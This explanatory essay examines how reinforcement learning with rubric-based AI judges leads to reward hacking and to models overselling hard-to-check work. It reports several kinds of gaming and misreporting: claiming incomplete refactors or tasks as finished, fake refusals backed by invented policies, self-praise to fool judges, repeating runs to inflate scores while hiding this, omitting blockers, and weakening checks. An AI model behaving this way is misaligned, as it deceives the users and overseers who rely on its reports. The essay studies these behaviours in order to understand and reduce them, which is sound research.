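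A teacher on a fixed salary may also keep encouraging curiosity because she cares about it. RLVR improves a model's advice only if practice at checkable tasks happens to carry over to giving advice.

The multitask model may fit AI companies better than it fits the AI models they train. A company has a limited number of researchers and chips. If customers and investors judge it by benchmark scores, it has a reason to move researchers and chips to whatever the benchmarks measure, much as the teacher moves her hours.

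### How far skills carry over

Yin and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of the same small model in different ways, with the same algorithm and number of training questions. They then tested every copy on mathematics, programming and open-ended conversation. They had trained one copy on mathematics problems with an answer key, and another on conversation, with rewards from a program that predicts which replies people would prefer.

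| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of either kind | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with an answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation with predicted preferences | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The first two columns show the percentage of problems the model solved, and the last shows how often an AI judge preferred its reply to a reference reply, adjusted for length. Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the training problems included almost no programming. It also made the conversation score much higher, but still only about half that of the copy trained on conversation. More checkable questions didn't close this gap, as another group's model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 for conversation.

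Conversation practice improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did, even though the rewards never used an answer key. This counts against a strict reading of verifier's law, since the model got better at a checkable task without having its answers checked. Yin and colleagues suggest that a program good at predicting people's preferences may also have learned something about which answers are correct. The small model may also have already had much of the ability and needed only a little training to use it. Most of the gain in mathematics came from the first 1,000 conversation questions, while conversation scores kept rising with more questions.

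These were small models that wrote single replies, so the results may not hold for a leading model that works on a project for days. The conversation scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second AI judge gave the conversation copy 21.9 instead of 61.2 and the mathematics copy 8.9 instead of 29.9, though it ranked them in the same order. Unlike the mathematics scores, which measure how many problems a model solved, the conversation scores measure an AI judge's preference, which is only a proxy for the quality of the replies.

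Skills don't always carry over even between checkable tasks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tested models on problems with several correct answers and required them to find more than one. How well RLVR prepared models for this depended on which reasoning strategies they had learned. Practice on problems with exactly one answer improved the results, even though those problems looked less like the test and were not uniformly harder. This suggests that developers may be able to improve transfer by choosing training tasks for the strategies they teach, and that a task's resemblance to the desired work can be a poor guide.

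Frontier models show striking cases of transfer. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that its robot skills improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. But a simulator can check whether a robot completed its task, so this is also transfer to a checkable skill.

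### Do all skills rise together?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) claimed that every capability the company could measure in its models had "followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord disputed this the same month.

Anthropic did offer evidence about skills that are harder to check. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in the wrong direction, and asked Claude what to do next. The best model of November 2025 chose a better step than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent.

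Another copy of Claude scored both measures, so the scores may partly reflect what Claude finds convincing, though in the second test the judge could see how the session turned out. With only 129 moments, chance could easily shift each figure by four points or more. Anthropic also chose moments when the human did badly, so the test is useful for comparing models with each other but not with people.

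It is also unclear whether Claude's coding and its choice of next step are improving on the same "curve", because they are measured on different scales. The speedup Claude achieved on a piece of code rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in about a year, while its choice of next step improved by 13 points in five months. The claim covers only what Anthropic can measure, so it can't settle whether skills that nobody measures well are keeping up. Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

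Ryan Greenblatt came to a different view from his own work with AI. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he estimated AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he put it between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on the more varied tasks of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. He also thought AI's taste and judgement were poor in many fields and improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He based these estimates on a limited number of trials, and he expected the time horizon to be far shorter if the AI had to succeed nine times in ten.

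Greenblatt's explanation only partly supports verifier's law. Developers can train AI more easily on tasks that are easy to check, but AI can also do these tasks more easily because it can write its own tests, run them and fix whatever fails. He suspected that this mattered more than the training. A commenter on his post suggested another reason: large software projects are easy to split among many workers who know little about the whole. If either is right, much of the gap in performance between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work would remain even if developers found a perfect way to train on both.

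AI doesn't always do well at work that is easy to check. Greenblatt gave his AI system two large software projects, and it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. But on an AI research task that was also easy to check, it made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

METR looked for a gap within programming between AI's scores on automatic tests and how often human reviewers accept its code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain open-source software reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68 per cent of a sample of human changes that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After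 that adjustment, the AI's acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than its score on the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected some changes because the code was untidy and others because it didn't solve the problem.

METR's acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. This would be the most direct evidence that checkable skills are improving faster, but METR called it weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The AI also could not respond to the reviewers, as a human programmer normally would, and all the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

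Freelance work offers evidence that AI also improves at work that is hard to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often people judged an AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's, on projects such as jewellery design, floor plans and animated advertisements. The best result rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in under eight months, partly because of better tools. Developers could not have used an automatic check to train a model directly on these projects. The researchers built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

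So AI can improve quickly at work that no program can reliably mark. But a person can still compare a floor plan with a professional's and see which is better, so these projects are harder to check than the sorting function and easier to check than the memo. Together, the studies give good reason to think that AI is better at checkable work, but much weaker reason to think that the gap is growing.

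### Good enough to use

Even if AI is best at checkable work, a firm that pays for a model to write a sorting function can also have it write a strategy memo for very little more. For the firm to use the model this way, the memo only needs to seem better value than one from its own staff. Skills learned in other kinds of work can also carry over to strategy, so a model can become passable at it even if its developer never finds a good way to train it in strategy.

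In November 2026, for example, Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month (One Useful Thing, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It wrote a marketing plan and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Someone can check its reading of the agendas against the originals, but whether the business was a good idea depends on whether anyone pays for it, which could take a year to find out.

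Mollick thought the model fell short of human experts in some important areas, but its weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer mainly simple errors. If that is typical, buyers will find it harder to tell where AI is still weak, and will be less likely to avoid using it there. Training that favours checkable work therefore weakens the claim that AI will become good at work that can't be checked, but it does little to stop people from giving AI that work.

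## What happens when AI is trained on work that is hard to check?

Developers can train a model directly on medical advice, research plans or business memos by having a judging model score its answers against a rubric. This replaces the automatic checks used in mathematics and programming, so developers don't have to rely on skills carrying over from those fields. A rubric score is only a proxy for real quality, and experiments since 2024 give some idea of how far such proxies diverge from it.

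### From rubric to reward

Somebody first has to write the rubrics. Doctors wrote those for HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gains 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not recommending professional help if numbness or similar symptoms develop. Experts' time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the rubrics, sometimes from a reference answer or a published paper.

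During training, the model typically writes 8 or 16 answers to each question without seeing the rubric. The judge marks each answer against the rubric, and the rest works as in RLVR.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reported strong gains from this method in medicine and science. The trained model also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, so it had learned more than how to get high scores from a judge.

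### A memo that gains marks as it gets worse

Suppose the developer uses the earlier rubric for the market-entry memo with two more criteria, and the model writes two memos.

| Criterion | Points | Short memo | Long memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the size of the market from a named source | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discusses the cost of pulling out | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Names the main competitors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
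| Lists at least three risks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Opens with a summary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Includes an important figure without a source | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (total divided by 16) | | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The short memo correctly advises the firm to stay out because a licensing rule would wipe out its profit. The long memo recommends entering. It lists nine risks, puts the licensing rule seventh, and wrongly assumes that the firm can get an exemption. The long memo scores above the average of 0.78 and the short one scores below it, so training makes memos like the long one more likely and memos like the short one less likely.

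The judge applied the rubric correctly here, but the rubric has no criterion for whether the advice is right. A third memo might include a statement that the cost of pulling out was weighed carefully, but no other mention of it. If the judge still awards the 4 points, the judge has made a mistake.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more careful judge would catch the empty claim but still prefer the long memo to the short one. The developer could deduct points for false statements about regulations, but then the judge would have to know the regulations.

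### Errors by the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Scale AI, measures the two problems separately. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 scientific questions in others. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On a sample of training questions, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92 per cent of both.

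Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn marks and calculated the share of those marks that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving full marks when an answer met only some parts of a criterion, inferring a claim that the answer never made, and accepting a statement that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

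Before training, the weak judge was only slightly less accurate than the other judges. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, using a 100-point accuracy measure. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap of about five points became a serious problem once training began to favour whatever the weak judge got wrong. The panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge was, so its verdicts are a useful second opinion but shouldn't count as the truth.

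### Gaps in the rubric

To find gaps in the rubric, the same researchers had leading models compare answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric, and score each answer's overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). In medicine, scores fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge therefore prevented more than half of the decline, but by these scores, training still left the model worse than it had been at the start.

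The medical run with the strong judge shows the conflict most clearly. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it did not. Compared with the original answers, the trained model's scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They were also nearly three times as long.

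The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. An expert who can list what a good memo should contain can hardly list every way it might mislead. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers didn't train another model on rubrics with a different balance.

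The size of the fall also depends on the judging criteria. Judges had to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which heavily penalizes a model that has learned to write at length. On questions from HealthBench, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points overall. So the model did get worse on the questions most like those in training, but that harm may not be typical of medical questions in general.

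Rubrics that a model writes without help can have simpler gaps. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of a rubric that checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer that did so but got another fact wrong still received full marks. Developers can look for such gaps before training by searching for bad answers that score well.

### Stopping before the score peaks

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked models throughout training. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used new rubrics to mark the model's answers to new questions.

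For the largest model in medicine, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. By then, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the maximum length. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would still have risen and fallen together.

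The paper is named after its remedy, which is to ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria in each rubric at each training step. The program scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A memo whose only advantage is a neat opening summary then often gets no credit for it.

Suppose one memo is 6 points ahead of the average because of a single criterion, and another is 6 points ahead because it gains 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both memos keep a lead of 3 points on average. But the variance of the lead is:

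variance = 0.5 × 0.5 × (sum of the squared leads on each criterion)

This comes to 9 for the first memo and 1.5 for the second, so the reward for the single trick is much less reliable. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, as percentages.

| Questions and method | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
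|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In science, the score ended 21.5 points below its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points below with dropout, so dropout prevented only about a quarter of the decline. Dropping similar criteria as a group worked slightly better. If three criteria all reward good organization, dropping each independently with a 50 per cent chance removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a group removes them half the time. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

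A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have a better model than one who used dropout and trained to the end. The peak is hard to recognize, though, because the training score keeps going up. Here the stronger judge could be used to find it. That judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, but it only had to mark answers occasionally.

The Scale AI researchers found a signal that needs no second judge. They measured how much more likely the model was to write a given answer when it could see the rubric than when it couldn't. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But it can't reveal a gap in the rubric. With the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking even as the answers got worse by other standards.

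### Praise, blessings and false claims of success

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a single bias in each of eight training runs:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

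The feature was one of four things, which were particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a certain layout. The experiments tested each one on medical questions and on an instruction-following task. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It started exploiting the bonus for blessings in medicine after 68 steps, and the bonus for self-praise in the other task after 478. It tended to find a bias sooner if the feature already appeared often in good answers, though six runs are few to judge by. This pattern makes sense, since training would then reinforce the feature along with the good work.

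The planted biases could do considerable harm. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The problem did not show up on some general tests. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the model that learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model with ordinary training.

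The same group built an AI agent that read the training records and looked for the point where the exploitation began. It found all six cases, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. The exploits were crude and planted one at a time, so real ones may be harder to spot.

Self-praise can also emerge when nobody plants a bias. In the October 2026 experiments in *OPD Before RL*, one group of models first learned to imitate answers by a larger model that had been shown the rubric and told to get the highest score. The group then went through rubric training on science questions. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the answers for mentioning the rubric or containing assurances about their own correctness, structure or length.

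One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The judge gave full marks to an answer that omitted the derivation but claimed to present it, to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the criteria. Another model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for unsupported claims. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could therefore detect unsupported claims when instructed to, and the developers could have fixed this particular error with a better instruction. The researchers also found a way to prevent most of these errors from the start. The smaller model wrote its own answers, instead of copying the larger model's finished ones, and learned from the larger model which word should come next. It then went through the same rubric training. The search flagged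 only 1.7 per cent of its answers, and its score barely changed when the judge marked them again.

### People make the same mistakes

Human judges would cost more, but they might not do much better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that after models were trained with human feedback, people approved more of their answers, but the answers were not necessarily correct more often. On a question-answering task, people misjudged answers 42.9 per cent of the time before the training and 58.5 per cent after it. On programming tasks, the error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent.

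The people in the study became more likely to accept wrong answers, and in question answering they more often did so with complete confidence. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often, so flaws in the reward seem to have been the main cause. The researchers could count the mistakes because both tasks had right answers, but nobody could have made such a count for the memo.

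The later experiments with AI judges show the same pattern and record how it develops during training. They also make it less likely that the cause is a human weakness, such as tiredness or a preference for confident prose. Any judge that is easier to fool than to satisfy will have the same problem.

### Do better judges close the gap?

The Scale AI results suggest that better judges help a great deal, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained smaller judges to agree with GPT-OSS-120B, their standard of quality, and then used these judges to train other small models on general requests for up to 1,200 steps.

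Judges that gave a score immediately all eventually failed. Larger judges took longer to fail, but the models still came to get nearly perfect marks from them while the models' scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B didn't prevent this.

Judges that reasoned before giving a score only appeared to solve the problem. Models trained with them did better and better by GPT-OSS-120B's standard too, but the researchers found the same strategy in all 100 answers they checked. When one user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, said that platform policy forbade it to write essays, and added a line to suggest that its response had ended. It then wrote an assessment that praised the refusal, and made up the policy it had cited.

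The trick still fooled GPT-OSS-120B after researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to describe it. It also fooled GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 judged a creative writing test, the model using the trick beat a standard competitor about 90 per cent of the time, which put it ahead of several leading models of 2025.

Testing the judges before training would not have predicted these results. On ordinary answers, a judge that reasoned and a judge that used rubrics agreed almost equally well with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, scoring 89.3 and 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. But training with the reasoning judge produced answers that fooled GPT-OSS-120B, while training with the rubric judge produced answers that fooled only that judge.

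Given these results, studies that rely on a stronger AI judge are more convincing when they find harm than when they find progress. A drop in the stronger judge's score, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, probably reflects a real problem, but a rise may mean either that the model improved or that it learned to fool both judges.

### Where rubric training has worked

The best evidence of progress comes from people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Like the memo, a research plan can look good and still fail. Language models extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and a copy of the original model judged the plans.

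Twenty-five experts in machine learning then compared the model's plans for 100 research goals from before and after training. Three experts had 45 minutes to review each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 per cent of the time and gave its plans an average mark of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training. They also rated 84 per cent of the rubric criteria as necessary for a good plan.

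The plans did not improve in every way. Experts found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4 per cent of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 43.7 per cent. The plans resemble the long memo, which includes more but is harder to act on. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' prediction that they would lead to better results is also a proxy for what would actually happen, though a much better one than the training score.

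Goel and colleagues took precautions that probably mattered. They penalized any plan over 750 words, because plans had kept getting longer in early experiments. They also checked progress with a stronger model, whose scores began to diverge from the training judge's around step 120, and they used the version from step 100. Training for longer might have given a worse result.

Other evidence is weaker. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three people with research experience compared 30 pairs of reports by two AI systems. The system whose rubrics came from collected evidence won 15 comparisons on how well evidence supported the claims, tied 8 and lost 7. The other system had also learned from rubrics, so the result suggests that better rubrics help, but it is little evidence of whether training with rubrics beats training without them. In *OPD Before RL*, rubric training raised one model's science score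 from 0.705 to 0.829 even when a separate judge had to quote the text that earned each mark. But that judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the Scale AI experiments.

### Small models, short runs and no better judge

Most of these models had between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters and were far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Size may matter less than expected, though. When the Scale AI researchers repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger models got higher marks from the panel, but the share of new marks that the panel rejected still rose by about 25 percentage points. These experiments can't show whether a leading model might do the real work so easily that it has little to gain from tricks, or might find tricks that no judge notices.

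Researchers also usually did each run only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The runs were short as well, and a judge that still works after 500 steps may fail later. The fake refusals that Liu and colleagues found brought rapid gains only after 700 to 1,000 steps, which is longer than most of the other runs, although steps in different experiments aren't strictly comparable. However, the developers of a commercial model can stop training early, as Goel and colleagues did.

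The most successful precautions all relied on a better judge than the one used in training. Developers of small models can cheaply rent a stronger model for this. Goel and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use and would need human experts. Their comparison of two models took 225 hours of experts' time, so they could do it only once, after training was over.

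## Do today's models make hard-to-check work look better than it is?

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the commercial models he used had plenty of these faults. He based this mostly on large, difficult projects he had given to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Commercial models might still have fewer of these faults than the models in the experiments, because the companies that sell them have better judges than most of those experimenters, more money for experts, and customers who complain.

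### Work that looked finished

When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a large task with loose instructions, it regularly left out parts of the work but said it had finished. Its final message often gave a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and played down the missing parts or didn't mention them. It tended to skip the trickier parts, which a program couldn't easily check. If he asked whether it had followed the instructions in full, it usually said at once that it hadn't.

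Greenblatt saw similar behavior on small jobs. One AI ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. He discovered the failure only when he tried to use the machines. Another AI wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of one of the steps. When he asked to see examples, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, but it found the flaw immediately once he asked whether there were any issues.

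Opus 4.6 left fewer large gaps, perhaps mainly because it could handle five times as much text at once. But Greenblatt saw it cheat more. In hacking exercises, for example, a model might simulate part of an attack, which can be a sensible first step, and then present the mostly simulated attack as a complete success. On some sets of very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt had switched to such tasks around the time it came out, so he couldn't fairly compare the two models.

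### The refactoring that left the old code running

Greenblatt's fullest example is a refactoring, which means reorganizing a program's code. He wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job while it works on another, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model first wrote a plan that listed the changes and the need to test them. The plan made it fairly clear that the whole program was to use asynchronous code.

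The model then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but it left the program running on the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests all passed, because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

Greenblatt did a quick spot check and found that things didn't work. When he asked the model how the new code worked, it didn't mention that much of the job was missing. When he asked whether it had done the refactoring, it said no. He then told it to remove the old versions and make everything use the new ones. It did only part of this and again didn't say so. He had to ask several more times whether it had completed everything.

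He suspected the tests were part of the reason, since they called the old functions. Training may have penalized the model both for changing tests and for making them fail. Moving the tests to the new code would also have made any faults easier to see.

This task was not especially hard to check, since a programmer could search the code for calls to the old functions and see in a minute that the program still used them. The tests didn't help because they covered what the program did before, and Greenblatt had asked for something new. So even for a programming task with tests, he depended on the model's report to know where to look.

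### Asking another model to check

Greenblatt got a reasonable picture of fairly simple work by having a second copy of the model review it, as long as he told the reviewer to be critical and not to trust the existing write-up. This worked less well on the difficult projects. The AI reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and even then a persuasive write-up occasionally fooled them. When the AI doing the work launched its own reviewer, its instructions sometimes made the review more lenient.

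In one project, several AIs tried different ways to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked another model to describe their approaches and merge them. One approach got its much better score by blatant cheating. The merging model didn't point this out, and he wasted time having it tune the combined version. When he asked about cheating, it told him straight away.

He estimated that prompts and reviews designed for the specific problem solved about 80 per cent of one issue and about 50 per cent of a related one. He also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately if it had itself used reviews to decide what to work on. This resembles the rubric experiments, in which a judge's marks became less informative as a model was trained to raise them. Nobody was training the model here, but the project kept whatever its reviewers liked, which may have been enough to produce a similar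 effect.

Other work also suggests that AI review is useful but limited. The Center for AI Safety cites OpenAI's finding that the automatic grader for GDPval, a test of professional tasks, agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That gap is small, but the grader wasn't grading work that an AI had already revised to satisfy a reviewer.

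### Why Greenblatt blames the grading

Greenblatt calls the general pattern apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to make work seem successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks it is a mix of habits that earned good scores in training and something like motivated reasoning, not a secret plan or sabotage. He suspects the main cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

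As a made-up example of how this could happen, suppose a task has one tricky part, which the model has an even chance of getting right. The grader takes off 3 points if it notices that this part is broken or missing. It always notices a broken part, but it notices a missing one only one time in five unless the model mentions the omission.

| What the model does | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Tries the tricky part | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
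| Leaves it out and says so | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Leaves it out and says nothing | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |

Training would favor leaving the part out without saying so, and a report that admitted the omission would score lowest. The developer could reverse this by giving credit for admitting omissions or by using a grader that detects them.

Greenblatt had some doubts about his explanation. The models might instead be applying habits from other tasks because they had too little sensible training on hard-to-check ones. He wasn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers graded all their current training tasks perfectly. Some people had told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks. He thought Anthropic might have trained its models more on tasks that are hard to grade, which made them better at such work but also more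 likely to game it. If so, a developer who dropped those tasks from training to remove the problem would also lose some of the skill.

He could not inspect Anthropic's training, so this remains an informed guess. The best support for it comes from experiments in which researchers control the training, such as those with rubrics. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety group, studied what OpenAI's o3 model did when people's instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward, and found that it increasingly favored the grader as training went on. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects this and many similar findings for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

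### Beyond one expert's experience

Greenblatt is one expert reporting on his own, unusual use of AI. He often left groups of AI agents to work alone on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He said this probably made the problems more common and easier to see, and that someone working closely with a model on ordinary programming would encounter them much less. He also kept no systematic count. His account is good evidence that these problems occur, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often other users encounter them.

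Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models more systematically on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

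The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled a manager who read only the report.

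Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, again grading the work by hand. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A buyer comparing them by the index would not have seen this gap. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to rely on a model to review its own work.

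These scores measure the quality of the work, but a model can do poor work and still describe it honestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), another Epoch study, gives more direct evidence about the descriptions. The researchers asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently published, which neither model had seen.

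Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's method didn't help. But both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and chance typically moves a single run about 2 points either way. The best of ten runs will then score about 53, so anyone who sees only that run will think the method gained 3 points.

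Both models' working notes show they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but either way they had to check every result themselves.

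Here it was easy to compute the score but hard to judge whether it meant anything. A reader could find out by rerunning the method several times, though that would use up much of the computing the AI was supposed to save.

OpenAI has found a related fault in its own models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced them. This evidence is valuable because the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate the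 problem.

The best figures Rogero cites for ordinary use come from Transluce, a research group that examined records of real coding sessions. It found high rates of overselling and of agents weakening the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2 per cent as flagrant or highly consequential. Serious cases therefore seem uncommon in everyday programming, as Greenblatt expected.

Much of the other evidence in Rogero's survey concerns cheating on tests. In June 2026, for example, the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful attempts. Nobody has a similar count for strategy memos, so the claim that models behave worse on hard-to-check work still depends heavily on the experience of people like Greenblatt.

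### Could it be something simpler?

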